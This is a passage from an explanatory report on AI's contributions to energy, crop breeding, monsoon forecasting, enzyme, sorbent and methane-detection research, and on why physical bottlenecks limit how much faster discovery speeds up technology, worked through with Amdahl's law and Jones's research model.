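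The method works best when the new cells resemble the ones in the training data. Cells with a different chemistry may wear out differently, and researchers then have to run full-length tests to retrain the model. Cells in cars also age while parked, which a few weeks of rapid cycling may miss. Carmakers will still want long tests of the final product, but they can use early prediction to rule out poor designs first.

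Researchers now want to automate more of the measurement itself. AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026) describes SPIRE, a project at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California that will let AI agents adjust X-ray beams, direct robotic arms and interpret the data during an experiment. Its samples will range from battery cells to plant stems. SLAC announced the project in October 2026, so there are no results yet. Faster measurement would not improve a poor material, such as the electrolyte from Microsoft's search, which conducted ions far too poorly to reach lifetime tests.

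### Electricity grids: faster studies and long queues

Before a new solar farm or power station can connect to the grid, engineers carry out an interconnection study. They check whether its electricity would overload a line or push the voltage outside safe limits, in normal conditions and after another line or power station fails. If so, the developer may have to pay for upgrades.

The central calculation is called power flow. It finds the voltage at every connection point, or node, that makes the electricity entering and leaving each one balance. For node i, the equation for real power is

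P_i = Σ_j V_i V_j [G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)]

where P_i is the power that enters the grid at the node, V is the size of the voltage, θ is its timing within the alternating-current cycle (the phase angle), and G and B describe the lines between nodes. A similar equation covers reactive power, which helps to maintain the voltage. The equations are nonlinear, so software starts with a guess and improves it step by step. One calculation is quick. A full study needs an enormous number of them, because engineers have to combine different levels of demand, different weather and different equipment failures.

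A neural network can learn to estimate the answers from cases that conventional software has already solved. Graph neural networks suit both grids and crystals because both are sets of points with links between them. The safest way to use such a network is as a filter. Suppose a study has 100,000 cases and exact software takes one second on each, or about 28 hours in total. If the network rules out 98% of them as clearly safe, the software can check the other 2,000 in about 33 minutes. However, the network has to be very reliable near the safety limits, because a single missed overload could cause a blackout.

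Faster calculations may shorten the study of a grid connection much more than they shorten the wait for one. Projects wait for others ahead of them in the queue, and when one withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. After the studies, someone has to fund new lines and transformers, get permits and build them. If a hypothetical project waits four years and the calculations take two months of that, software that made them instantaneous would shorten the wait by only about 4%. Showing that AI speeds up connections therefore requires data on when projects applied and when they started to supply power, not just on how fast the software runs.

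### Underground resources: choosing where to drill

Geothermal plants use heat from underground, usually by bringing up hot water. Some of the best sites have no hot springs or steam at the surface to reveal them, and a deep well costs millions of dollars whether or not it finds anything. Mining companies have a similar problem finding copper, lithium and other metals.

A model can combine maps of rocks and faults with measurements of gravity, magnetism, small earthquakes and the temperatures in old wells. It learns which combinations tend to occur near known deposits, then estimates the chance of success at each new site. Geologists drill where the chance is high or where they would learn the most from a cheap test hole, which is another use of active learning. For example, if a well costs $10 million and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $100 million on average. Raising the success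 rate to one in four would cut that to $40 million, even without faster drilling.

Models have few known deposits to learn from, and these may not be typical. Explorers have already found most of the obvious deposits, so a model trained on them may be poor at spotting hidden ones.

Zanskar, a start-up in Utah, uses AI to look for hidden geothermal systems. In December 2025 it announced that it had found one in Nevada, called Big Blind, and that drilling had confirmed both heat and rock that water can flow through. Drilling results are much better evidence of a geothermal system than a high score on a map of likely sites. The company's view that AI was decisive is harder to check, because its geologists also chose the site and studied it on the ground. To isolate AI's contribution, Zanskar would need to publish its ranked list of sites before drilling and then report every dry hole.

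KoBold Metals, a Californian company that uses AI to explore for minerals, is best known for Mingomba, a large copper deposit in Zambia. Other companies had found copper there before KoBold invested in 2022, so the discovery was not a result of KoBold's models. The models may well help the company work out the shape of the deposit and decide where to drill next. Turning a deposit into a mine still takes years of planning, financing and digging.

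Governments are paying for more work of this kind. The first 278 projects of the US Genesis Mission cover nuclear energy, fusion and the extraction of critical minerals, among other fields, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department chose them in July 2026, too recently for results.

### Saving energy and speeding up research

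Many of the largest estimates of AI's value to the energy system have little to do with research. The IEA estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by an amount equal to about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, though it did not think companies were on course to adopt them that widely. It also estimated that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines, for example by using sensors to work out how much current a line can safely carry in the day's weather.

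These operational savings come from running factories, buildings and grids better, and they can be very valuable even without new scientific discoveries. But unless the software keeps finding new savings, they are a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement.

A faster battery test, by contrast, can help with every later generation of batteries. If developers test more designs each year and the extra designs lead to better products, the technology could improve faster for as long as testing limits progress. The same software can also both speed up research and improve operations. On DIII-D, a controller that prevents tearing gives physicists more useful experiments, while in a power plant it would mainly keep the electricity flowing.

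## What has AI added to food, water and pollution research?

In these fields, AI has so far reached the most people by supplying information, such as when the monsoon will arrive or where methane is leaking. This information spreads quickly because it can be sent by text message, without building a factory, but many recipients don't act on it. Breeders have used statistical predictions from DNA to improve cattle and crops faster. Researchers have also used computers to propose new enzymes, membranes and carbon-capturing solids, but most of these are still in the laboratory.

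### Breeding: less accurate choices, made sooner

Plant breeders improve a crop by choosing the best plants as parents of the next generation. The breeder's equation gives the improvement they can expect:

gain per year = i · r · σ ÷ L

Here i is the selection intensity, which measures how far the chosen parents stand above the average plant. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between the breeder's estimates of the plants' genetic values and the true values. The genetic variation among the plants is σ, and L is the length of a breeding cycle in years.

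Breeders traditionally grow candidates in several places over several seasons before choosing among them. Genomic prediction lets them choose seedlings from their DNA, which is usually less accurate but much quicker. In the illustrative example below, the breeder keeps the best 10% of plants, which makes i about 1.75, and σ is 0.4 tonnes per hectare.

| | Field trials | Genomic prediction |
|---|---|---|
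| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cycle length | 8 years | 3 years |
| Gain per cycle, tonnes per hectare | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Gain per year, tonnes per hectare | 0.061 | 0.117 |

Each cycle achieves less, but the gain per year is about 1.9 times as large.

To make the predictions, breeders measure the yields of several hundred plant lines and read their DNA at thousands of markers, places where the DNA often differs between plants. A model estimates a small effect on yield for each marker. The predicted value of a new seedling is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the number of copies the seedling carries. If one marker adds 40 kg per hectare per copy and another subtracts 25 kg, a seedling with two copies of the first and one of the second scores +55 kg per hectare.

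Datasets usually have far more markers than plants, so an ordinary regression would fit the noise. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard dealt with this in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps* (2001) by pulling most of the marker effects towards zero. Much genomic prediction still uses this approach, which is closer to classical statistics than to a modern neural network. A new AI model therefore has to beat a strong method that breeders already use.

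Dairy cattle provide the best evidence of faster improvement. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) studied American Holsteins after breeders adopted genomic selection. The age gap between breeding bulls and their sires fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. Annual genetic gains in milk yield traits rose by roughly 50% to 100%, and gains in traits that are harder to breed for, such as fertility, rose three- to fourfold.

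Field results for crops are positive but harder to interpret. Beyene, Semagn and colleagues (2015) used genomic selection on eight maize populations for sub-Saharan Africa and tested the resulting maize under drought. Yields rose by an average of 0.086 tonnes per hectare per cycle of selection, and the final hybrids yielded about 7% more than conventionally bred ones. In the United States, Gaffney and colleagues (2015) compared the seed company DuPont Pioneer's drought-tolerant maize with leading hybrids at more than 10,000 locations. The drought-tolerant maize yielded 6.5% more where water was short and 1.9% more in good conditions. The company's breeders had used both genomic prediction and drought trials, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

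Newer models learn from the DNA sequence itself. A DNA language model learns to predict hidden letters in a genome from the letters around them. If it gives a mutation a very low probability, evolution has probably tended to remove that mutation, and a breeder may want to remove it too. PlantCaduceus, a model from 2025, learned from the genomes of 16 flowering plants and can apply what it learned to other species. Researchers mostly test such models on tasks like finding genes and harmful mutations, and good scores on those tasks do not guarantee higher crop yields.

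In the example above, the breeder's equation implies that raising the model's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.55 would add 10% to the gain per year, the same as shortening the three-year cycle by about three months. But the gain would not continue indefinitely without more fieldwork, because selection uses up genetic variation and predictions get worse as new plants become less like those in the training data. Breeders still need field trials to retrain their models and to test varieties before farmers buy them.

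### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) report in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* that roughly half of India's cultivated land depends on rain alone. Farmers who sow after the first showers can lose their seed if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. The national weather service has long predicted when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere.

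In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38.8 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would start in their area. The messages were in five languages, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The forecasts gave probabilities for up to four weeks ahead, so a farmer with savings or irrigation could take a risk that a poorer neighbour would avoid.

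Conventional forecasts solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI weather models learn how the atmosphere changes from decades of past weather, and some can run on a desktop computer. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six of these models predicted the local start of the monsoon. In central India, most models' forecasts for the next 15 days were about two days closer to the actual date than the historical average. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than the average.

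A leading physics-based model also did well in these tests, so AI's advantage was mainly in cost and speed. That speed let the researchers produce forecasts for monsoons as far back as 1965 and check them against rain gauges. Testing many years matters because each place has only one monsoon a year.

The historical average is also too easy to beat, because a farmer can see whether the rains have started. The chance that they will start next week, given that they haven't yet, is

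P(next week, given not yet) = P(next week) ÷ P(not yet)

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give an example from a region where the rains have not arrived by 26 June. Based on the historical record alone, the chance that they start in the following week is 9%. Given that they have not yet started, the chance is 42%, which implies that they start after 26 June in about a fifth of years.

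At longer range, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple calculation. The researchers therefore combined it with two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, and gave each source more weight at the range where it was most useful. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the rains started that week, 0 if they did not). In tests covering 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast's score for the week ahead was about 15% better than the simple calculation's. The improvement shrank at longer range but continued for forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

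The 2025 monsoon reached Kerala unusually early, by 24 May, and news reports suggested an early season. Its northward progress then stopped for almost three weeks. The combined forecast was the only forecast available to farmers that predicted the pause, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), a review by a group based at the University of Chicago.

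It is less clear how much the messages helped. In telephone surveys in two states, 31–52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, mostly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers may tell government call centre staff what they think the staff want to hear.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with a different forecast. Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive a monsoon forecast, insurance or neither (*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, 2025). The forecast came from a German climate institute about 40 days before the rains, and the researchers do not describe it as AI. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon learned that it would come sooner and invested more. Those who had expected an early one planted less land.

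Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the villages that received the forecast, although the statistical evidence was only moderately strong. The farmers who invested more also produced more, but their profits did not clearly rise, perhaps because floods hit many of the villages that July.

The Innovation Commission found four other trials of weather forecasts in various countries, with average benefits of $5 to $141 per farmer. India's programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million in total. Michael Kremer, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who helped lead the work, told the University of Chicago that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. India's forecasts would reach that return if they were worth an average of $2.70 to each farmer. That is plausible, but it assumes that the messages worked about half as well as the least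 successful forecast in the four trials.

*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank statement that AI forecasts saved small farmers in the state as much as $560. This is four times the highest average in the trials, and "as much as" describes the best case, so the figure should not be taken as a typical benefit.

Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's yields or profits are a poor test of a forecast. A farmer warned of a possible drought may sensibly buy hardier seed that yields less, and if the drought does not come, the forecast will seem to have done harm. The researchers prefer to measure whether farmers change their decisions. This is a fair way to judge whether farmers find a forecast useful, but it does not measure how much more food they grow.

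In 2026 the weather service introduced its own local forecasts, which combine AI with conventional models and are typically off by about four days, according to Outlook Business. That year its separate forecast for Kerala was nine days too early. One good season in 2025 is therefore little evidence of reliability, and the local forecasts need several more years of testing.

### Enzymes that break down plastic

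PET, the plastic in most drinks bottles, is made of long chains held together by ester bonds. Some enzymes can cut these bonds and release the original ingredients, which factories can turn into new PET. Natural enzymes work slowly on solid plastic and often stop working at the temperatures that soften it.

AI can help in three ways. One is to suggest changes to a known enzyme. A neural network examines the atoms around each amino acid (one of the units that make up a protein) and predicts which amino acid would fit there best. Where the prediction differs from the natural amino acid, researchers can test the swap in a laboratory. Lu, Diaz and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to make the enzyme FAST-PETase. Three of its five mutations came from the network and two from an earlier enzyme. At 50 °C, FAST-PETase almost completely broke down samples from 51 plastic containers within a week.

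A second use is to search databases of natural proteins. In *Glycolysis-compatible urethanases for polyurethane recycling* (2025), researchers in China used a graph neural network to look for enzymes that break down polyurethane, the plastic in foam mattresses. The best one still worked in a strong solution of diethylene glycol, a chemical that recyclers use to loosen the foam. The enzyme broke down almost all of a kilogram-scale batch in eight hours.

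The most ambitious approach is to design an enzyme from scratch. A chemist specifies the few amino acids that will cut the target molecule and where they should sit around it. A diffusion model, similar to those that generate crystal structures, then builds a protein backbone that holds them in place. Other networks choose the remaining amino acids and predict whether the protein will fold correctly. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), Lauko, Pellock and colleagues used this method to make working enzymes that cut ester bonds. But they tested the enzymes on small molecules in solution, which are much easier to reach than the tightly packed chains in a plastic bottle.

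| Enzyme | How researchers found it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LCC-ICCG (2020) | Engineering guided by the enzyme's structure | At least 90% of pretreated PET in 10 hours at 72 °C |
| FAST-PETase (2022) | Neural network plus earlier mutations | Almost all of untreated PET packaging in a week at 50 °C |
| AbPURase (2025) | Neural network search of natural enzymes | Almost all of a kilogram-scale batch of polyurethane in 8 hours |

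These results came from different plastics and conditions, so they cannot be used to rank the enzymes. Arnal and colleagues (2023) compared four PET enzymes under conditions closer to those in a factory. LCC-ICCG, which researchers had engineered without a modern neural network, converted 98% of the plastic in 24 hours. FAST-PETase was too slow for industrial use. Several members of the team worked for Carbios, the French company commercialising LCC-ICCG, but the test is still a reason not to judge an enzyme by its best laboratory result.

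Carbios has run a demonstration plant since 2021, but in December 2024 it postponed construction of its first commercial plant while it looked for more funding. A faster enzyme lowers only some of a recycler's costs, which include collecting and grinding the plastic, heating the tanks and purifying the products. The recycler also has to compete with cheap new plastic made from oil.

### Membranes and sorbents

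Many carbon-capture projects need a sorbent, a solid that takes up carbon dioxide and releases it again when heated or put under a vacuum. Chemists are especially interested in metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by carbon-based links. Metals and links can be combined in so many ways that nobody could make every MOF.

A computer search builds a library of possible frameworks and simulates how gas molecules would settle in their pores. A machine-learning model trained on some of these simulations can then estimate the rest. One common measure is selectivity:

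selectivity = (CO₂ taken up ÷ nitrogen taken up) ÷ (CO₂ in the gas ÷ nitrogen in the gas)

For example, suppose an exhaust gas contains 15% carbon dioxide and 85% nitrogen, and a sorbent takes up 15 times as much carbon dioxide as nitrogen. Its selectivity is 15 ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85), or 85. Real exhaust gas also contains water, which can fill the same pores, so a material that is highly selective in dry gas may be useless in a chimney.

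Boyd, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019) searched a library of more than 300,000 metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) for pore shapes that hold carbon dioxide but not water. They made two of the materials, and both continued to capture carbon dioxide in humid gas. However, such libraries can be unreliable. In 2025 White, Gibaldi and colleagues checked 14 MOF databases for metal atoms with implausible charges and similar faults. In most of the databases, more than 40% of the structures had errors, so a model trained on them can learn from materials that could not exist.

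Chemists at the University of Calgary developed CALF-20, the best-known framework to reach industrial testing, without an AI search. It captures carbon dioxide from moist gas, survives repeated steam cleaning and is fairly easy to make in bulk. A Canadian company, Svante, has tested it on exhaust gas from a cement plant. Orbital Materials, a start-up that designs materials with AI, announced in December 2024 that it would test a carbon-capturing material in an Amazon data centre, but the announcement included no performance measurements.

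Membranes separate substances by letting some through faster than others. Barnett, Bilchak and colleagues (2020) trained a model on about 700 polymers with known gas measurements and used it to assess more than 11,000 others. They made two of the most promising polymers, and both separated carbon dioxide from methane better than the accepted limit for polymers at the time. These were laboratory films, but an industrial membrane also has to be thin, free of holes and durable.

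AI models can search for desalination membranes that let water through faster, but these would save little energy, because the pressure needed to overcome the saltiness of seawater stays the same and good plants already use only about three times the theoretical minimum energy. Werber, Deshmukh and Elimelech argued in 2016 that researchers should therefore concentrate on membranes that keep out more salt and other impurities. A membrane that tolerated chlorine would also help, because operators could use chlorine to stop microbes growing on it.

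Removing PFAS from drinking water is even harder to simulate. PFAS are long-lasting industrial chemicals found in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. The US limit for two of the most common is 4 nanograms per litre, while natural organic matter in the same water can be hundreds of thousands of times more concentrated. A sorbent that captures PFAS in pure water may fill up with organic matter first in real water. The convincing test is to run real water through a column of the sorbent until PFAS start to come out, which can take months. Few AI-selected sorbents have been tested this way, though a water company would need that evidence.

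### Methane leaks and the people who can stop them

Methane causes about a third of current global warming, but most of it leaves the atmosphere within a decade or so. Stopping a large leak from an oil or gas site can therefore slow warming quickly.

Methane absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths. A satellite measures the light reflected from the ground, and software looks for places where those wavelengths are unusually weak. Analysts can then estimate the size of the leak:

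emission rate = extra methane in the plume × wind speed ÷ plume length

As an illustration, if a plume contains 2 tonnes of extra methane and is 3 km long, and the wind blows at 3 metres per second, the leak releases about 2 kg per second, or 7 tonnes an hour. Any percentage error in the wind speed causes the same percentage error in this estimate.

The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) looks for such leaks in data from more than 30 satellite instruments. Clouds and some kinds of ground can look like methane, so AI models first pick out the likely plumes, and every detection then goes to a human analyst. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press release, AI lets the analysts process 12 to 15 times more data and flagged 80–85% of the leaks they later confirmed.

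Few of the UN's methane leak alerts lead to action. The UN had issued more than 5,000 by June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). Governments and companies responded to only 1% of alerts in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to OGN News. Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports a response rate of 13% by July 2026. The UN wants 80% by 2030, a level only ten countries have reached.

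A response to an alert also doesn't guarantee a repair. In November 2026 the UN announced that 46 sources had stopped or reduced their emissions, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026). That is fewer than one source for every hundred alerts, although the share of leaks repaired is probably higher because a single source can set off many alerts.

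The UN's estimate of the climate benefit seems to be based on methane that escaped before the leaks were repaired. In July 2026 the UN equated the repairs so far with taking almost 24 million cars off the road for a year. Baker reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that the 41 sources stopped by then had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane. If methane is counted as 80 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, its effect over 20 years, that equals 96 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 4 tonnes for each of 24 million cars. Baker uses methane's effect over a century instead and gives a figure of 33.6 million tonnes, which would equal only about 8 million cars. The real benefit depends on how long the leaks would have continued without the alerts, which nobody knows.

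Better detection software would do little about the unanswered alerts. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* recommends that governments finish dealing with the most urgent leaks within 30 days. An official would pass the alert to the operator within the first two days, and the operator would have ten days to find the source and either repair it or plan the repair. The agency also advises governments to give these officials legal power to make companies act.

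### How the fields compare

| Field | Furthest stage reached | Where evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic prediction | Routine use by breeders | Harvests from crops chosen with newer DNA models |
| Monsoon forecasts | Messages to 38 million farmers | Effect of these messages on yields and incomes |
| Plastic-degrading enzymes | Kilogram-scale tests of an AI-selected enzyme | Cost and performance in a factory |
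| Membranes and sorbents | Laboratory tests, with at least one pilot planned | Long tests in real water and exhaust gas |
| Methane detection | Worldwide operation | Emissions that alerts prevented |

The fields where AI has reached the most users may not be the ones where technology will improve fastest. Monsoon forecasts and methane detection bring a one-time improvement unless they keep getting better, whereas genomic prediction can make crops improve faster for as long as genetic variation and field trials allow.

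## Why does faster discovery not mean equally fast technology?

Finding a new material or design usually takes only a small part of the time between an idea and a product. Even if AI made the search instantaneous, the later steps would take as long as before unless AI shortened them too. Mathematics and software can move much faster because people can check most of the work on a computer, whereas a battery has to be built, tested until it wears out, and then produced in a factory.

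### The limit on a partial speed-up

Suppose AI affects a share s of the time a project takes and makes that share a times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − s, and the rest now takes s/a. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/a)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

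Suppose a material needs 2 years of search, 3 of synthesis and 15 of scale-up and approval. AI that makes the search 100 times faster cuts it from two years to about a week, but the total time only falls from 20 years to 18.02, which is 1.11 times as fast. Even an instant search would save only about one more week, because the other stages would still take 18 years.

| What AI speeds up | New total | Overall speed-up |
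|---|---|---|
| Search, 100 times | 18.02 years | 1.11 |
| Search and synthesis, 100 times | 15.05 years | 1.33 |
| Scale-up and approval, 2 times | 12.5 years | 1.60 |
| Search and synthesis, 100 times; scale-up and approval, 2 times | 7.55 years | 2.65 |

Merely doubling the speed of the slowest stage achieves more than a hundredfold gain in both of the others.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that changing one does not affect the others. In practice, a better search can shorten the later steps by finding a material that is easy to make, but it can also waste laboratories' time on compounds that nobody can make.

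In February 2026 Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science division, suggested that AI could deliver the next 25 years of science in five (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). For a fivefold speed-up, AI must shorten steps that make up at least 80% of the total time, however fast it makes those steps. In the example above, search and synthesis make up only 25%, so AI would also have to shorten the factory work and the approvals to bring the whole path down to four years. Weil was talking about science in general, but his evidence came from mathematics.

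### Why mathematics and software are different

Weil pointed to a series of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had helped to solve in January 2026. Later that year, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) had thought AI might completely change how people do mathematics within a couple of years, and noted that the path from an insight to its verification is short. He warned that AI might "hit the wall of reality" with drugs and materials.

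A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can check every step. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so an AI can make thousands of attempts. Once a proof is correct, nobody has to manufacture it. If AI speeds up the work that takes 95% of the time by a factor of 100 (illustrative figures), the whole proof is finished about 17 times faster.

*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) compares software with drugs and computer chips. AI can screen billions of molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. AI can lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months, but a factory then has to make the chip and engineers have to test its reliability. With software, AI can go from question to test thousands of times without having to make or test anything physical.

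Some software is slow to develop because it has to be tested in the physical world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because they practiced on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

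Digital results also need independent checks. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $917. A post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that Google had not released the code, the logs or the thousands of lines of instructions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had copied existing programs.

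### Why the physical steps take years

**Ageing tests.** Buyers expect a solar panel to last for 25 years or more, and nobody wants to wait that long to find out whether it does. Engineers therefore heat the materials to make them age faster. For many chemical reactions, the gain in speed is roughly

acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where E is the energy barrier of the reaction that wears the material out, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the two temperatures are measured from absolute zero. Suppose people will use a material at 25 °C and engineers test it at 85 °C. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, the material ages about 96 times faster, so three months in the oven represent 24 years of use. If E is really 0.5, the same three months represent only six and a half years. Measuring E requires more tests at other temperatures. Heat can also cause failures that would never happen outdoors,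 or miss damage that comes from sunlight and frost.

A process that works in a flask may fail in a factory. A tank ten times as wide as another of the same shape holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface area, so it is much worse at getting rid of heat. Other problems take time to appear, such as impurities that build up when a plant reuses its solvent. Companies usually build a series of increasingly large pilot plants first, because a mistake in a full-size plant can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

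Permits take time because regulators need the results of physical tests and local people need a chance to object. The developers of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and began building it in 2023. A better cable would not have shortened that wait much.

Long-lived equipment slows the spread of new technology. If factories last 30 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, about one in 30 switches to a new technology each year. After five years, only about a sixth of them have it. Owners will scrap a working plant early only if building and running a new one costs less than running the old one, and few inventions lower costs that much.

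### Can AI shorten these steps too?

The best evidence that AI can speed up physical steps comes from batteries. Attia and colleagues' early predictions of cell lifetime gave a roughly 30-fold gain in one such step, whereas the simple example above assumed no gain.

But such predictions depend on data from similar cells that have already worn out, so the method should save more time on later versions of a known technology than on a completely new one.

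AI could also choose materials that are easier to scale up. Specialists at the US laboratory workshop that Dreves describes want autonomous laboratories to produce "born-qualified" materials, developed with cost and manufacturing in mind from the start. They called for AI systems that are rewarded for low cost and ease of manufacture as well as performance. This is sensible because a slightly worse material that a factory can make is more useful than an excellent one that it can't. It is still only a goal, and the workshop did not report a material that had reached the market faster this way.

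A much better product can be quicker to test. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI might achieve, Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect a benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

The same statistics apply to crop trials. The number of plots needed falls with the square of the effect, so a variety that yields 10% more needs about a quarter as many plots as one that yields 5% more, but the crop still takes a full season to grow. A larger improvement helps even less in durability tests, because a more efficient solar cell does not age faster in the oven.

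There is less evidence that AI speeds up permitting and construction. AI can draft an environmental assessment in an afternoon, but it can't make a court hear an objection sooner. The claim that AI will greatly shorten the path to market is currently based on a few good results in testing and on plans for the other stages.

### Delay and throughput

A technology's delay is how long it takes to reach the market, and throughput is the number of technologies that reach the market each year. AI could raise throughput even if each technology still took as long to get there, just as a wider pipe can deliver more water without making it flow faster.

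Suppose companies have enough pilot plants and engineers for 150 projects at once, and each project spends 15 years in scale-up and approval. Ten new projects can then start scale-up each year. If one in ten succeeds, one new technology reaches the market each year. The table shows how different kinds of help from AI would change this, again with illustrative figures.

| Change | Projects entering per year | Share that succeed | Technologies arriving per year |
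|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Ten times as many candidates, no better than before | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Better candidates | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| Failures spotted after 5 years instead of 15 | 25 | 1 in 10 | 2.5 |
| Ten times as many candidates and ten times the capacity | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

A longer list of candidates, such as millions of predicted crystals, achieves nothing by itself because the extra ones have to wait for a place. Spotting failures early helps a lot because nine projects in ten fail, and each failure occupies a place that another project could use. If failing projects leave after five years, the average stay drops from 15 years to six, and 25 projects can enter each year.

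In every row, a successful technology still spends 15 years in scale-up and approval. If AI improved the candidates in 2026, the additional technologies would start to arrive in about 2041.

Cutting the delay, by contrast, has a level effect. If every technology arrives two years sooner, the number arriving per year rises temporarily and then returns to normal. The exception is when each generation of a technology has to wait for the one before it. A shorter delay then shortens the time between generations, so the technology improves faster for as long as the pattern lasts.

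### What more intelligence is worth

Real research projects can respond to a bottleneck by moving money and people towards it. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this in a model of how AI affects research. (He is an economist at Northwestern University, and a different person from the Jones who observed that US growth has held at about 2% a year.) His results depend on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks are. The basic equation is

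rate of progress = ζ · Z^φ · (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is what researchers want to improve, such as the energy a battery can store. The output of each task is r, and ζ sets the basic pace. If φ is negative, progress gets harder as Z rises.

The strength of the bottlenecks depends on θ. At θ = 1 the formula takes an ordinary average, so high productivity on one task makes up for low productivity on another. At θ = −1 it takes a harmonic average, in which the weakest tasks matter most. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gave the example of two equally important tasks, each with a productivity of 1. If a machine becomes infinitely productive at one of them, the harmonic average rises only to 2.

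In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and close to −1 in the typical field. But they based these estimates on differences between members of research teams, so θ could be different for machines.

If machines become λ times more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

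(1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) · m)^(−1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

Here m is the share of research spending that does not go on people, about a third in the United States. With θ = −1, b is ½, and infinitely productive machines would make progress (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives only 1.5 for the same share. The difference arises because, once the machines cost almost nothing to use, spending on people can rise to 1.5 times its previous level within the same budget.

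Jones uses this to calculate the "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase he takes from Amodei. At first, a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up progress by about a third of 1%. The return then falls as the machines improve, because other tasks increasingly limit progress. The one-third share also includes buildings, materials and instruments such as microscopes, which cleverer software can't replace. If AI does only half of this non-labour work, even infinitely capable AI would speed up progress by just 44%.

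AI makes a much bigger difference when it takes over tasks that people do now. The next table applies Jones's model to a field where θ is −1 and machines initially do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | Speed-up if they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
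| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 75% | 8.1 | 36 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |

A tenfold acceleration is impossible in this example until machines take over slightly more than half of people's tasks. Beyond that point, the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how productive they are at each one. Machines that were only ten times as productive but took over 90% of the tasks would speed up progress more than infinitely productive machines that took over half.

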